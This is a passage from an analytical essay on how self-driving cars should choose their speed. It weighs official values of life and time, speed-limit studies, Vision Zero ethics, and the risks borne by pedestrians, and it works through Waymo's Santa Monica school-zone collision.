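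With only 202 crashes, the 1% figure must depend on very few deaths. The curves also use the speed at impact, which is lower than the travelling speed if the car has braked. But they suggest that a high exponent is plausible where there are many pedestrians, because the risk of death rises about 19-fold between 20 and 35 mph, close to the roughly 22-fold rise that an exponent of 5.5 would give. They also leave out the collisions that a slower car avoids altogether, which is a further benefit of lower speed.

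### Pricing a death and an hour

The value of a statistical life is the dollar amount that policymakers assign to preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not from what anyone would pay to save a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

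That is also the current US figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its March 2026 version, gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices and $13.7 million in 2024 prices. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises it for inflation and growth in real incomes.

The value of travel time likewise puts a dollar figure on an hour saved or lost. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides for road and rail grant applicants, gives $21.80 per person-hour and an average of 1.52 people per car. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a higher federal value of $28.20 for personal travel between cities. One reason for having such values, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance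 on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*, is that safety rules sometimes slow people down.

The slides show how the two prices work together. At an imaginary railway crossing, trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and seven people have died in ten years. Separating the road from the railway would save time worth $403,155 a year:

$$\tfrac{2}{60} \times 1{,}000 \times \$21.80 \times 1.52 \times 365$$

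It would also prevent 0.7 deaths a year, worth $9.59 million. The deaths count for about 24 times as much as the waiting.

At the official values of $13.7 million for a death and $21.80 for an hour, one death is valued the same as about 628,000 person-hours, or 72 years counted day and night. In the simple score $Q = -w \cdot I - D$ for a car weighing injuries against minutes of delay, the weight $w$ for a death would be about 38 million minutes.

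That weight can be applied to the 200-metre residential street, where creeping at 3 mph takes about two minutes longer than driving at 20 mph. With one person on board and nobody behind, creeping is worthwhile only if driving at 20 mph would kill someone more than once in about 18 million trips down the street. At an assumed average risk of 7.5 deaths per billion kilometres, it would kill someone about once in 670 million trips, so creeping would be far too slow. But a street with children behind parked cars is more dangerous than average, and whether creeping is justified there depends on how much more dangerous it is.

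The US Department of Transportation values the time lost in a two-minute wait at the same hourly rate as a longer delay. Its 1997 guidance noted that some analysts had questioned this and argued that people can use a large block of saved time but can do little with a small one. If they are right, this method overstates the cost of slow driving on short trips, where the car loses seconds. But ten small delays in a day may add up to a missed appointment, and a rule that ignored each delay would also ignore the total.

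### The speed with the lowest total cost

Let $T$ be the value of an hour for everyone in the car, $V$ the value of a statistical life and $p$ the number of deaths per kilometre at a reference speed $v_0$. At speed $v$, one kilometre takes $1/v$ hours. With an exponent of 4 for deaths, the cost per kilometre is

$$C(v) = \frac{T}{v} + pV\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4$$

As the car speeds up, the time cost falls and the cost of deaths rises. The total is lowest where a small increase in speed saves exactly as much on one as it adds to the other, which means setting the derivative to zero:

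$$-\frac{T}{v^2} + \frac{4pVv^3}{v_0^4} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v^5 = \frac{T\,v_0^4}{4pV}$$

With $T$ = $20 an hour, $v_0$ = 60 km/h, $p$ = 7.5 deaths per billion kilometres and $V$ = $13.7 million, the best speed is about 57.5 km/h.

Suppose that a self-driving car is five times safer than this at every speed, so that $p$ is a fifth as large. The formula's best speed rises by a factor of $5^{1/5}$, or 1.38, to about 79 km/h. At that speed, deaths fall from 6.3 to 4.6 per billion kilometres, whereas they would fall to 1.3 if the car stayed at 57.5 km/h. Driving at the higher speed therefore gives up about two thirds of the possible reduction in deaths in exchange for shorter journeys.

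This happens whatever prices are put on deaths and time. At the best speed, the cost of deaths is always a quarter of the cost of time, so when the car becomes safer, both fall by the same proportion, here 28%. With a higher exponent, the car speeds up less, but deaths also fall less, by only 22% when the exponent is 5.5.

Using the official US values, $T$ is $33.14 an hour for a car carrying 1.52 people. There is no official value of $p$ for a given street, so it stays at 7.5 per billion kilometres except where the table lists a different value.

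| Inputs | Best speed (km/h) | Best speed if the car is five times safer (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| One person on board, exponent 4 | 59 | 81 |
| 1.52 people, exponent 4 | 64 | 88 |
| 1.52 people, exponent 5.5 | 60 | 77 |
| 1.52 people, exponential model | 61 | 76 |
| 1.52 people, exponent 4, injuries cost as much again as deaths | 55 | 76 |
| 1.52 people, exponent 4, road ten times as dangerous | 40 | 55 |

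The prices make little difference to the best speed. Because of the fifth root, doubling the value of a life lowers that speed by only 13%, so people who disagree about whether a life should count for $7 million or $14 million will choose fairly similar speeds. The danger of the particular road matters more in practice because it varies much more, and a rule-writer would do better to measure that danger than to argue about the exact value of a life.

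The formula also omits fuel, pollution and speed limits, and it assumes that the car's safety advantage is the same at every speed. An empty robotaxi on its way to the next customer has no passenger's time to save, so by this formula it should drive more slowly than one carrying a passenger, unless that would delay other people.

If a speed limit keeps the safer car at 57.5 km/h, the public keeps the whole reduction in deaths. In the example, the limit costs about $29 million in passengers' time for each death prevented, roughly twice the official value of preventing a death. A regulator could still defend the limit but should be aware of this cost.

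### What happened when speed limits changed

Economists have tested this trade-off between time and safety on real roads. In 1987 Congress allowed US states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. Most did, and economists could compare them with the states that didn't. Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), found that speeds rose by about 4%, or 2.5 mph, in the states that adopted the higher limit, while the fatality rate rose by about 35%. For a 4% increase in speed, the power model would predict a 17% rise in the fatality rate with an exponent of 4, and a 24% rise with an exponent of 5.5.

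The study estimated that drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At average wages, that comes to $1.54 million per death in 1997 prices, with a sampling error of about a third. Official valuations today treat one death as equivalent to 628,000 hours, so by that standard the higher speed limit saved only a fifth of the time needed to justify it. The study shows what the states accepted, which may differ from what their voters would have chosen if they had seen the figures.

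In *What Is the Optimal Speed Limit on Freeways?* (2015), Arthur van Benthem studied speed limit increases in the western United States in 1987 and 1996. Raising the limit by 10 mph made traffic 3 to 4 mph faster and led to 9–15% more accidents and 34–60% more fatal ones. He also found more air pollution near the roads and a 9% higher rate of fetal deaths.

Van Benthem then separated drivers' own gains and losses from the effects they impose on others. For a driver who considers only his own time, fuel and risk, going faster makes sense if he values a statistical life at $6 million or less. For society as a whole, the higher limits would have been worthwhile only if that value were below $0.9 million. Both studies concern human drivers on fast roads, so neither can be used to set a robotaxi's speed in a city. But the gap between the two thresholds is a good reason not to let passengers or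 robotaxi companies choose the speed by themselves. In a 2009 review, Elvik likewise concluded that letting drivers in general choose their speed freely is unlikely to be best for society.

### Many small delays against one death

The official prices imply that about 19 million two-minute delays are as bad as one death. Many people will find that absurd, and would say that no number of two-minute delays is as bad as a death.

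Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, examine what goes wrong when a policy simply adds up expected harm. They extend their causal definition of harm by giving each harm a size. If an action caused outcome $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$, its harm is

$$\max\{0,\; \min(d,\, u(o')) - u(o)\}$$

where $u$ is the person's utility and $d$ is the default utility, as before. If several alternatives were possible, the largest result counts.

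In one hypothetical example, a driverless car can travel at the speed limit or at 80% of it. A trip at the limit ends in a fatal accident once in a million times, and a slower trip half as often, which corresponds to an exponent of about 3 in the power model. A quick, safe arrival is worth 1, a slow one 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so the car should drive slowly. But most people in the example drive at the limit and want a car that does the same, even after hearing the numbers.

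Beckers and colleagues explain this with probability weighting, an idea from decision theory. People often treat a chance of 1 in 2,000,000 as zero rather than as half of 1 in 1,000,000, especially if they have never experienced a fatal crash. If the calculation replaces that probability with zero, the fast car's expected harm is zero while the slow car's is still 0.1, which explains the preference for the limit.

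This describes what people want well, but it is a poor guide for setting a fleet's speed. At the example's rate, a fleet as busy as Waymo's, with about 500,000 rides a week, would kill someone every two weeks at the speed limit and every four weeks at the lower speed. A passenger may be able to ignore a risk that small, but the company that sets the speed for every trip can't. People also sometimes give small risks too much weight. Beckers and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's observation that many Americans switched from flying to driving after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and that more people died as a result.

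They then take up a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who compares three events:

- A: one person dies prematurely.
- B: five million people have moderate headaches.
- C: five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death.

Most people think A is worse than B, even if the number of headaches is much larger. They think C is worse than A, which makes sense because C means about five deaths. But their ranking forms a cycle, because they also seem to think B is worse than C. They see nothing wrong with five million people driving to a shop for headache pills at that level of risk.

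Beckers and colleagues reply that Norcross uses C for two different stories. In the comparison with one death, the risk comes from a poisonous gas, which people overweight because it is new and frightening. In the comparison with headaches, the risk comes from driving, and people hardly notice it. This removes the contradiction in people's judgments, but it doesn't tell a regulator which weighting to use. Since the probability of death is the same in both stories, it is hard to see why the regulator should use either.

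Economists reply more directly by asking whether each of 19 million people would accept a 1 in 19 million chance of death to save two minutes. Nobody proposes to kill a chosen person to save the others time. At the official prices, the risk and the two minutes are each worth about 73 cents. People make similar choices every day when they cross a busy road to reach a nearer shop. If all 19 million accept the risk, one death is expected, but each person has taken a risk that was worthwhile for them.

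The reply works well when the people at risk are also the ones who save time. It also helps with a child passenger if her parents choose for her as they would for themselves, but it doesn't help with a pedestrian who never rides in the car.

*Quantifying Harm* describes another way to keep trivial delays from adding up. The default can be a range of outcomes, rather than a single one, that count as neither harm nor benefit. If a trip normally takes 18 to 22 minutes, any arrival within that range would add nothing to the total, however many passengers there were. The drawback is that a company could slow every trip to 22 minutes and none of the lost time would be counted.

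### Refusing the exchange

Vision Zero, which Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997, rejects trading lives for time. Its long-term goal is that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. In *Vision Zero: An ethical approach to safety and mobility* (1999), Claes Tingvall and Narelle Haworth base speed limits on the force a human body can survive. They propose a long-term maximum of 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where they can hit each other from the side and 70 km/h where they can collide head-on. Before people can travel faster, the road has to be changed, for example by adding a central barrier.

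If the speed limit near pedestrians is set by how hard an impact the human body can withstand, a programmer has to treat safety as a constraint. A car that becomes five times less likely to hit pedestrians still can't drive past them at 79 km/h, so all of the safety gain goes to preventing deaths.

Economists object that every speed limit trades some safety for time, even if nobody says so. The IIHS figures support them. At 20 mph, just above 30 km/h, about 1% of pedestrians who are hit die and nearly half have at least a moderate injury. With a car of median height, the risk of serious injury is already 9% at 15 mph. Someone who would not accept any serious injury to save any amount of time would have to set the limit below 30 km/h and then keep lowering it. Defenders of Vision Zero can reasonably answer that most cars brake before they hit anyone, and that 30 km/h is one part of a system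 that also includes separate paths and better vehicles, but that is an argument for accepting a small risk.

The other objection is about consistency. Suppose one rule adds 3 million hours of travel time for each death it prevents, while a rule elsewhere would add 300,000. If people will tolerate only so much delay, a regulator who refuses to compare the two rules could prevent one death with the first without noticing that the same delay could have prevented ten under the second.

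The objection is convincing for choosing between safety measures, but it doesn't show that the official price is high enough or that the speed should rise whenever cars become safer. Vision Zero's insistence on keeping safety gains also has a practical advantage, because nobody knows $p$ precisely for a new driving system, and a company that overestimates how safe its cars are would use the formula to justify driving too fast.

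### Who gains the time and who takes the risk

The cost formula has one $V$ and one $T$, as if the same person bore both the danger and the delay. In a robotaxi, the passenger benefits from the time saved, while much of the danger falls on people outside the car. If half of the expected deaths were outside the car and the company ignored them, the best speed with the official values would rise from 64 to 73 km/h.

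Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that the car's user should by default bear more of the risk than an innocent outsider. In his example, Jerry's well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control through no fault of his and heads for Janey, sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit Janey or go into a ravine with Jerry inside. Unlike Janey, Jerry chose to travel in a way that he could have known might endanger somebody, and he could have refrained without unreasonable sacrifice. Since the programmer has no special duty to either of them, Kauppinen concludes that the car should direct more of the risk towards Jerry. Because Jerry's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, perhaps with a 4 in 5 chance of the ravine.

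The philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold that a user like Jerry is merely unlucky, because he did the same as every other user. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame but not responsibility for creating the risk. This answer is more convincing for someone on a pleasure drive than for a blind passenger on her way to a hospital. By Kauppinen's test, people aren't responsible for a risk if avoiding it would have been unreasonably burdensome, and she may have no other way to reach the hospital.

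Kauppinen writes about crashes that have become unavoidable, not about speed. But if users should bear more of the risk in the last second before a crash, they probably shouldn't be free to shift it onto pedestrians during the rest of the trip. The simplest way to include his view in the formula is to give deaths outside the car more weight. If half of the deaths are outside the car and each of those counts double, the best speed falls from 64 to 59 km/h.

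Kauppinen also limits which losses can be added together. If a driver must risk either permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or starting a rock slide that destroys a thousand empty parked cars, he thinks the driver should let the rocks fall, because the car owners' losses are individually too small to outweigh the injury. Lost minutes would presumably be too small as well. But if the rule applied to every trip, a self-driving car could never drive, since every trip carries some risk of such an injury. Kauppinen avoids this by comparing claims in a particular emergency, and he acknowledges the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's point that everyday driving may require trade-offs between risk and efficiency.

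Beckers and colleagues offer a formal alternative. The policy-maker lists in advance the groups that a policy must not burden unfairly. These could include pedestrians, or the residents of a poor neighbourhood that robotaxis use as a short cut. The total harm is the sum of the harms to all individuals, plus a penalty $\alpha$ if the average harm to any listed group exceeds the average for everybody by more than $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is large enough, a policy that keeps every listed group within this limit will always rank above one that doesn't.

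The penalty stays the same no matter how far the harm exceeds $\beta$, so once a policy has incurred it, any further harm to pedestrians adds only its ordinary amount to the total. If every available speed burdens some listed group, the penalty cancels out and the choice depends only on the plain sum. Putting a weight on each outside death avoids both problems, but someone has to choose the weight.

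Economists usually reply that the sum measures efficiency, and that governments can deal with fairness separately, for example through taxes or compensation. Most people are also passengers at some times and pedestrians at others, and over a lifetime they gain from a road system that keeps moving. Both points are weaker for robotaxis than for roads in general. Money can only partly compensate an injured pedestrian, and it can't compensate a dead one. Some people who walk along the streets also don't ride in robotaxis, because they are young children who won't order a ride for years or because they can't afford one. A faster robotaxi puts them in more danger and saves them hardly any time, so there is a strong case for weighting their risk more heavily than the passenger's.

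## Choosing a speed

The formula for the best speed depends on how dangerous a street is, and few streets have enough crashes for anyone to measure the danger accurately. But nearly every street has a speed limit, set by a public authority as a compromise between risk and travel time. A company whose cars keep to the limit doesn't have to decide for itself how much a life or an hour is worth, but it still has to choose a speed at or below that limit.

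### How authorities set limits

American engineers have traditionally set speed limits by measuring how fast people drive when nothing is holding them up. They find the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed (the 85th percentile) and post a limit close to it. If speeds on a road average 30 mph with a standard deviation of 5 mph, the 85th percentile is about 35 mph, so the limit would be about 35 mph. They reason that most drivers judge a road sensibly, and that the police can't enforce a limit that most drivers ignore.

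This method lets drivers, who gain the time, set the compromise. It leaves pedestrians out of the measurement, and as van Benthem found on freeways, the speed that suits a driver is higher than the speed that suits everyone. Limits can also creep upwards, because if a higher limit makes people drive slightly faster, the next survey will support a higher limit still. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, criticised the method for this reason in a 2017 study of speeding. It also found no strong evidence that the 85th percentile is the safest speed on every type of road. In the 2023 edition of the federal manual on traffic signs, the 85th percentile is one of several factors in setting a limit, along with crash history and the road's surroundings.

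Some speed limits are based on how fast people already drive. Others are based on the risk of injury, such as Vision Zero's limit of 30 km/h (19 mph) near pedestrians. For the same road, the first method could give a limit of 35 mph and the second 20 mph, so a robotaxi that obeys every sign will balance safety and speed differently in different towns.

Treating the limit as society's decision is also a problem because an authority may post 65 mph expecting most people to drive at 70. A car that never exceeds 65 then follows a compromise between safety and speed that nobody quite intended.

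### What the limit leaves open

Drivers must also adjust their speed to the conditions. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable given the weather, visibility, traffic and road surface, whatever the posted limit. German law goes further where children are present, requiring drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so that they do not endanger the children. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?* that the posted limit is not always the appropriate speed.

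The right speed can be very different from the posted limit. Recently, two police cars weaved across a California freeway to slow traffic because people were working on the road ahead. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, a Waymo car tried to pass them in the left lane until they blocked it. The Waymo should have matched the police cars' speed, regardless of the posted limit.

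### Keeping up with speeding traffic

Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023) found that 33% to 49% of human drivers in San Francisco and Phoenix were speeding, depending on the type of road and its location, according to Sherwood News. A robotaxi that keeps to the limit may therefore be much slower than the cars around it, particularly on freeways.

*Waymo's Highway Launch*, from the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy, argues that a car doing 65 mph in traffic at 75 to 80 mph is "a rolling obstacle" that forces other drivers to brake and change lanes. The arithmetic supports part of this. If traffic has $k$ cars per mile travelling at speed $u$, then $k(u-v)$ cars an hour pass a robotaxi travelling at a lower speed $v$. With 20 cars per mile at 77 mph, 240 cars an hour pass a robotaxi doing 65 mph, and none pass one doing 77 mph.

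The newsletter relies on a study by David Solomon, *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964). Solomon took the speeds of nearly 10,000 drivers who had crashed and compared them with speeds measured on the same rural roads. The crash rate formed a U-shaped curve, lowest near the average speed of traffic and higher for drivers who were much slower or much faster.

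Critics soon questioned the high crash rates Solomon had found for slow cars. His speeds for crashed cars came from accident reports, so they were often guesses. In 1970, White and Nelson showed that such errors can produce a U-shaped curve even if speed has no effect on crash risk. Few cars travel at very low or very high speeds, so wrongly placing even a handful of crashes there greatly inflates the crash rate. Solomon also counted cars that were slowing down to turn, and turning itself puts a car at risk. When West and Dunn left out turning vehicles in a 1971 study, most of the extra risk to slow drivers disappeared.

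Later researchers reconstructed crashes to estimate speeds more accurately. In 1997, Kloeden and colleagues did this for 151 cars in Adelaide and compared them with 604 cars that had not crashed. In 60 km/h zones, the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, and slower drivers were at no greater risk than those driving at average speed. In a 2006 review, Aarts and van Schagen found that cars much faster than the surrounding traffic crashed more often in every study, but that the evidence about much slower cars was inconclusive. They also found that roads with larger differences in speed tend to have more crashes. This is a reason for everyone to drive at similar speeds, but it doesn't show that slower drivers should be the ones to change.

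Driving at 77 mph instead of 65 also adds risks that the count of overtakings leaves out. The car has 40% more kinetic energy and needs about 22 metres more to stop, even with quick reactions and hard braking. A driver who misjudges an overtaking may hit the slower car while going only 12 mph faster than it, but a faster car may still have most of its original speed when it reaches a stationary queue.

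The case for obeying the speed limit is stronger in cities, because pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the risk. Moran (2025), in *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit*, writes that people on the pavement or in a bike lane feel less anxious near a Waymo because it drives smoothly and keeps to the limit. A large fleet that keeps to the limit may also slow the drivers behind it. Waymo estimates that compliance with speed limits in San Francisco and Phoenix could prevent 82 deaths a year. The company is estimating the benefit of its own policy, and the figure must depend mostly on human drivers slowing down.

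Koopman adds that people who speed risk a ticket or jail, while a computer has no such deterrent. A California law that took effect in July 2026 partly addresses this by letting police give the manufacturer of a driverless car a notice that the car broke a traffic rule. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

Speeding is generally illegal even when everyone else is doing it. California prohibits driving so slowly that it blocks normal traffic, unless the driver is slow for safety or to obey the law, and it requires slower vehicles to keep to the right. A robotaxi doing 65 mph in the right-hand lane therefore complies with both rules. The state's 2018 regulations for driverless cars allowed them to break a traffic law where necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. A company could argue that matching traffic qualifies, but it would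 need better evidence than Solomon's curve. If 75 mph is safer on some freeway, the authority should raise the limit there so that everyone can see and dispute the decision.

### What Waymo and Tesla do

Waymo's policy is to follow the posted limit, although its cars may go slightly faster in some cases, such as when changing lanes. According to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*, a spokesperson said the cars may exceed the limit on freeways by a few miles per hour for safety "in extraordinary circumstances". When the freeway service launched, the newsletter Understanding AI predicted that the cars could end up driving much more slowly than the traffic.

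Waymo withdrew from freeways in November, which has removed that problem for now. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the withdrawal followed a ban in California. The DMV acted after Waymo cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and not because of the difference in speed.

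Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), lets drivers choose a speed profile. The manual listed Chill, Standard and Hurry, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. In October 2025 Tesla added Mad Max, which it described as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Drivers could also set a percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit to match traffic. Tesla removed that control in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*. The same article describes a driver whom Colorado police stopped the following month for going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. He blamed the software, but the police held him responsible.

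The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, took the same view when it asked Tesla for information about Mad Max. The agency said the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (Claims Journal, 2025). It had already opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes. A speed profile lets the driver, who benefits from the time saved, choose how much risk to impose on others, and the threat of a ticket is supposed to limit that choice.

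In a robotaxi nobody is driving, so that argument no longer works. Videos show Tesla robotaxis travelling 5 mph or more above the limit, according to Sherwood News. Tesla enthusiasts defend this as matching the traffic, while the company did not answer the outlet's questions. In September 2026 somebody petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla robotaxis for exceeding limits in active school zones, where the matching-traffic defence is weakest because the people at risk are on foot. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the petition covers 1,000 cars. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, which can show that a car was speeding but not how often it happens. The agency lists no crashes. It is still deciding whether to investigate, with a deadline of about 21 January 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

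Tesla is seeking approval for its assistance system in Europe and has promised that the cars there will not exceed the speed limit by more than 10%, according to *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. If all traffic sped up from the limit to 10% above it, fatal crashes would rise by 46%, according to the power model with an exponent of 4.

### Stopping within the distance the car can see

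"Drive to the conditions" can be partly turned into a formula. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $\tau$ the delay between something coming into view and the brakes taking effect, and $a$ the deceleration. The car travels $v\tau$ before it starts to brake and $v^2/2a$ while braking, so it needs a distance of

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Solving for $v$ gives the highest speed from which it can stop within $d$:

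$$v_{\max} = -a\tau + \sqrt{a^2\tau^2 + 2ad}$$

Suppose the car can see 50 metres of clear road. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and hard braking at 8 m/s² on a dry surface, it can drive at up to 60 mph. If a wet road halves the braking, the maximum falls to 43 mph. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react can drive at only 42 mph on the dry road. The formula accounts for these conditions through $d$ and $a$, which a car can estimate.

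The British Highway Code similarly tells human drivers to be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. But the formula assumes that the obstacle is already ahead, in view or at the edge of view. A child behind a parked car comes from the side, so a clear view down the street doesn't help. As the car reaches each gap between parked cars, the speed that the formula allows falls to zero because the distance to the gap does.

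To get a usable speed, the programmer needs an assumption about how the child moves. Suppose she comes into view $y$ metres to the side of the car's path and runs towards it at speed $w$. She reaches the path after $t = y/w$ seconds. If the front of the car is closer than $vt$ when she appears, it will pass before she gets there. If it is further away, it has to be able to stop. Both cases are safe if the stopping distance is no more than $vt$, which gives

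$$v \le 2a(t-\tau)$$

For a child running at 3 m/s, the car can drive at about 17 mph if it stays 2 metres from where she appears. At 1.5 metres the limit is 11 mph, and at 1 metre it is 5 mph. Where there is room, the car can therefore drive about 6 mph faster by moving half a metre further from the parked cars. The formula ignores the possibility that she runs into the side of the car, and a child on a fast electric bike would require a much lower speed. Mobileye's RSS also depends on stated assumptions about what other people will do.

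### The Santa Monica collision

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts about a real case of this kind, which happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo was driving away from an elementary school after dropping off a passenger. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but its front right corner hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

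The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that investigators had found no evidence of speeding. The NTSB's published summary doesn't include that finding, and the agency says every aspect of the crash is still under investigation. The available numbers don't show that the car broke the lower limit either. If it left the school zone at 15 mph, gentle acceleration of under 1 m/s² would have been enough for it to reach 17 mph before braking.

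According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists a speed of 6 mph. The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph figure but has not published the impact speed or how much distance the car had to stop.

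The only figure for that distance comes from *Recent accident just shows that Waymo vehicles drive too aggressively*, a letter to the *Los Angeles Times* by Jack Debes, a retired accident reconstructionist. He puts it at 15.5 feet (about 4.7 metres) and says the car would probably have stopped in time from 16 mph.

His figures fit the formula. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car at 17 mph covers 1.5 metres before it starts braking. It then has 3.2 metres left and is still moving at just under 6 mph when it reaches the girl. From 16 mph it needs 4.63 metres to stop, which leaves it 7 centimetres short of her. At 15 mph, the limit 40 feet earlier, it would have had about half a metre to spare.

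The delay and the braking rate are assumptions, and a letter is weak evidence for the distance. But Debes's conclusion does not depend on any of them. If the brakes act without delay and the car slows from 17 to 6 mph at a steady rate, the speed from which it would just have stopped in the same distance is

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

Any delay raises this slightly, to 16.1 mph under the assumptions above. So if Waymo's published speeds are right, driving about 1 mph slower would have avoided the collision, provided the girl had appeared at the same distance.

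### Which human would have done better?

Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If Debes is right that there were 4.7 metres of room, and the driver braked as hard as the car did, that speed implies a reaction time of about 0.47 seconds. This is quick for a person, and anyone who took longer than 0.62 seconds would have hit her before braking. On these figures, Waymo's model does not assume an unreasonably slow driver.

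The comparison also assumes that the human would have been driving at 17 mph. The same calculation can be repeated for other speeds, keeping the distance and braking the same:

| Speed before braking | Car's impact speed (0.2 s delay) | Human's impact speed (0.47 s delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 16 mph | Stops in time | 12 mph |
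| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |

A parent creeping past the queue at 10 mph would not have hit the girl, despite reacting more slowly than the Waymo. Someone driving at the legal limit would have hit her at 25 mph. Both are realistic drivers. Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, points out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones.

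Waymo's comparison covers only whether the car reacted better than a person once the girl came into view, which it probably did. In its *ODI Resume* (2026) on the collision, NHTSA asks whether the car showed "appropriate caution" in the seconds before that, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians about. To answer that question, the car should be compared with a driver who sees the queue, realises that children may be getting out, and chooses a speed accordingly.

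Waymo now has a model that could make this comparison. The 14 mph figure came from its previous model, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), published in June while both federal investigations were still open. The previous model focuses on when a human would react to a threat. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) present the new model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. According to Waymo (2026), it can also simulate a driver who anticipates danger and avoids it earlier. Waymo's announcement does not apply the new model to the Santa Monica collision. That would be a good test, because it could show that the car should have been driving more slowly. British law's standard of a careful and competent driver calls for the same kind of comparison.

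### The price of driving more slowly

Debes proposes that Waymo's cars should pass stopped vehicles at no more than 10 mph. Travelling 100 metres takes about 22 seconds at 10 mph and 13 seconds at 17 mph, a difference of about 9 seconds. At the official US value of time of $21.80 an hour, this delay costs a single passenger less than 6 cents.

If each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides included one such stretch with one passenger, the total cost would be about $1.4 million a year. At $13.7 million per life, the rule would be worthwhile if it prevented one death every nine or ten years across the fleet, not counting injuries or delays to other drivers. The Santa Monica car had no passenger, so slowing down would have delayed only the company, by a few seconds, and anyone behind the car.

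The delay depends heavily on what counts as a stopped vehicle. If the rule covers only queues and double-parked cars near schools at drop-off time, few trips will include even 100 metres of road where it applies. If it also covers ordinary parked cars, it will apply to much of a city. A 3-kilometre trip along such streets would take about 11 minutes at 10 mph, instead of four and a half at 25 mph. The narrow rule causes so little delay that adopting it doesn't require much evidence, but the broad one would require much more.

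The collision can't provide that evidence, because after any crash at a low impact speed, someone can show that driving slightly slower would have avoided it. If the car had been travelling at 16 mph and the girl had appeared 4.5 metres away, someone could have made the same argument for 15 mph. Repeating the argument after every crash would lower the speed until the car never moved. The argument is also based only on the trip that went wrong, and leaves out the trips on which slowing down achieved nothing or caused a driver behind to overtake dangerously.

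A single event is also weak evidence of how often such collisions happen. If they occur at random, seeing exactly one is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a long-run average of anything from 0.03 to 5.6 over the same amount of driving, a roughly 200-fold range. Estimating the risk per trip would also require knowing how many times the cars have driven past schools safely.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for that number for each car. It has also asked how the company determines the speed limit in a school zone and how its cars detect groups of children. The public text of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers.

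## Writing safety rules as fixed limits

After the Santa Monica collision, people argued about whether 17 mph had been a reasonable speed. Mobileye designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to settle such arguments before the car sets off. Engineers write down the worst behaviour the car has to expect from other road users, then calculate the distances it must keep.

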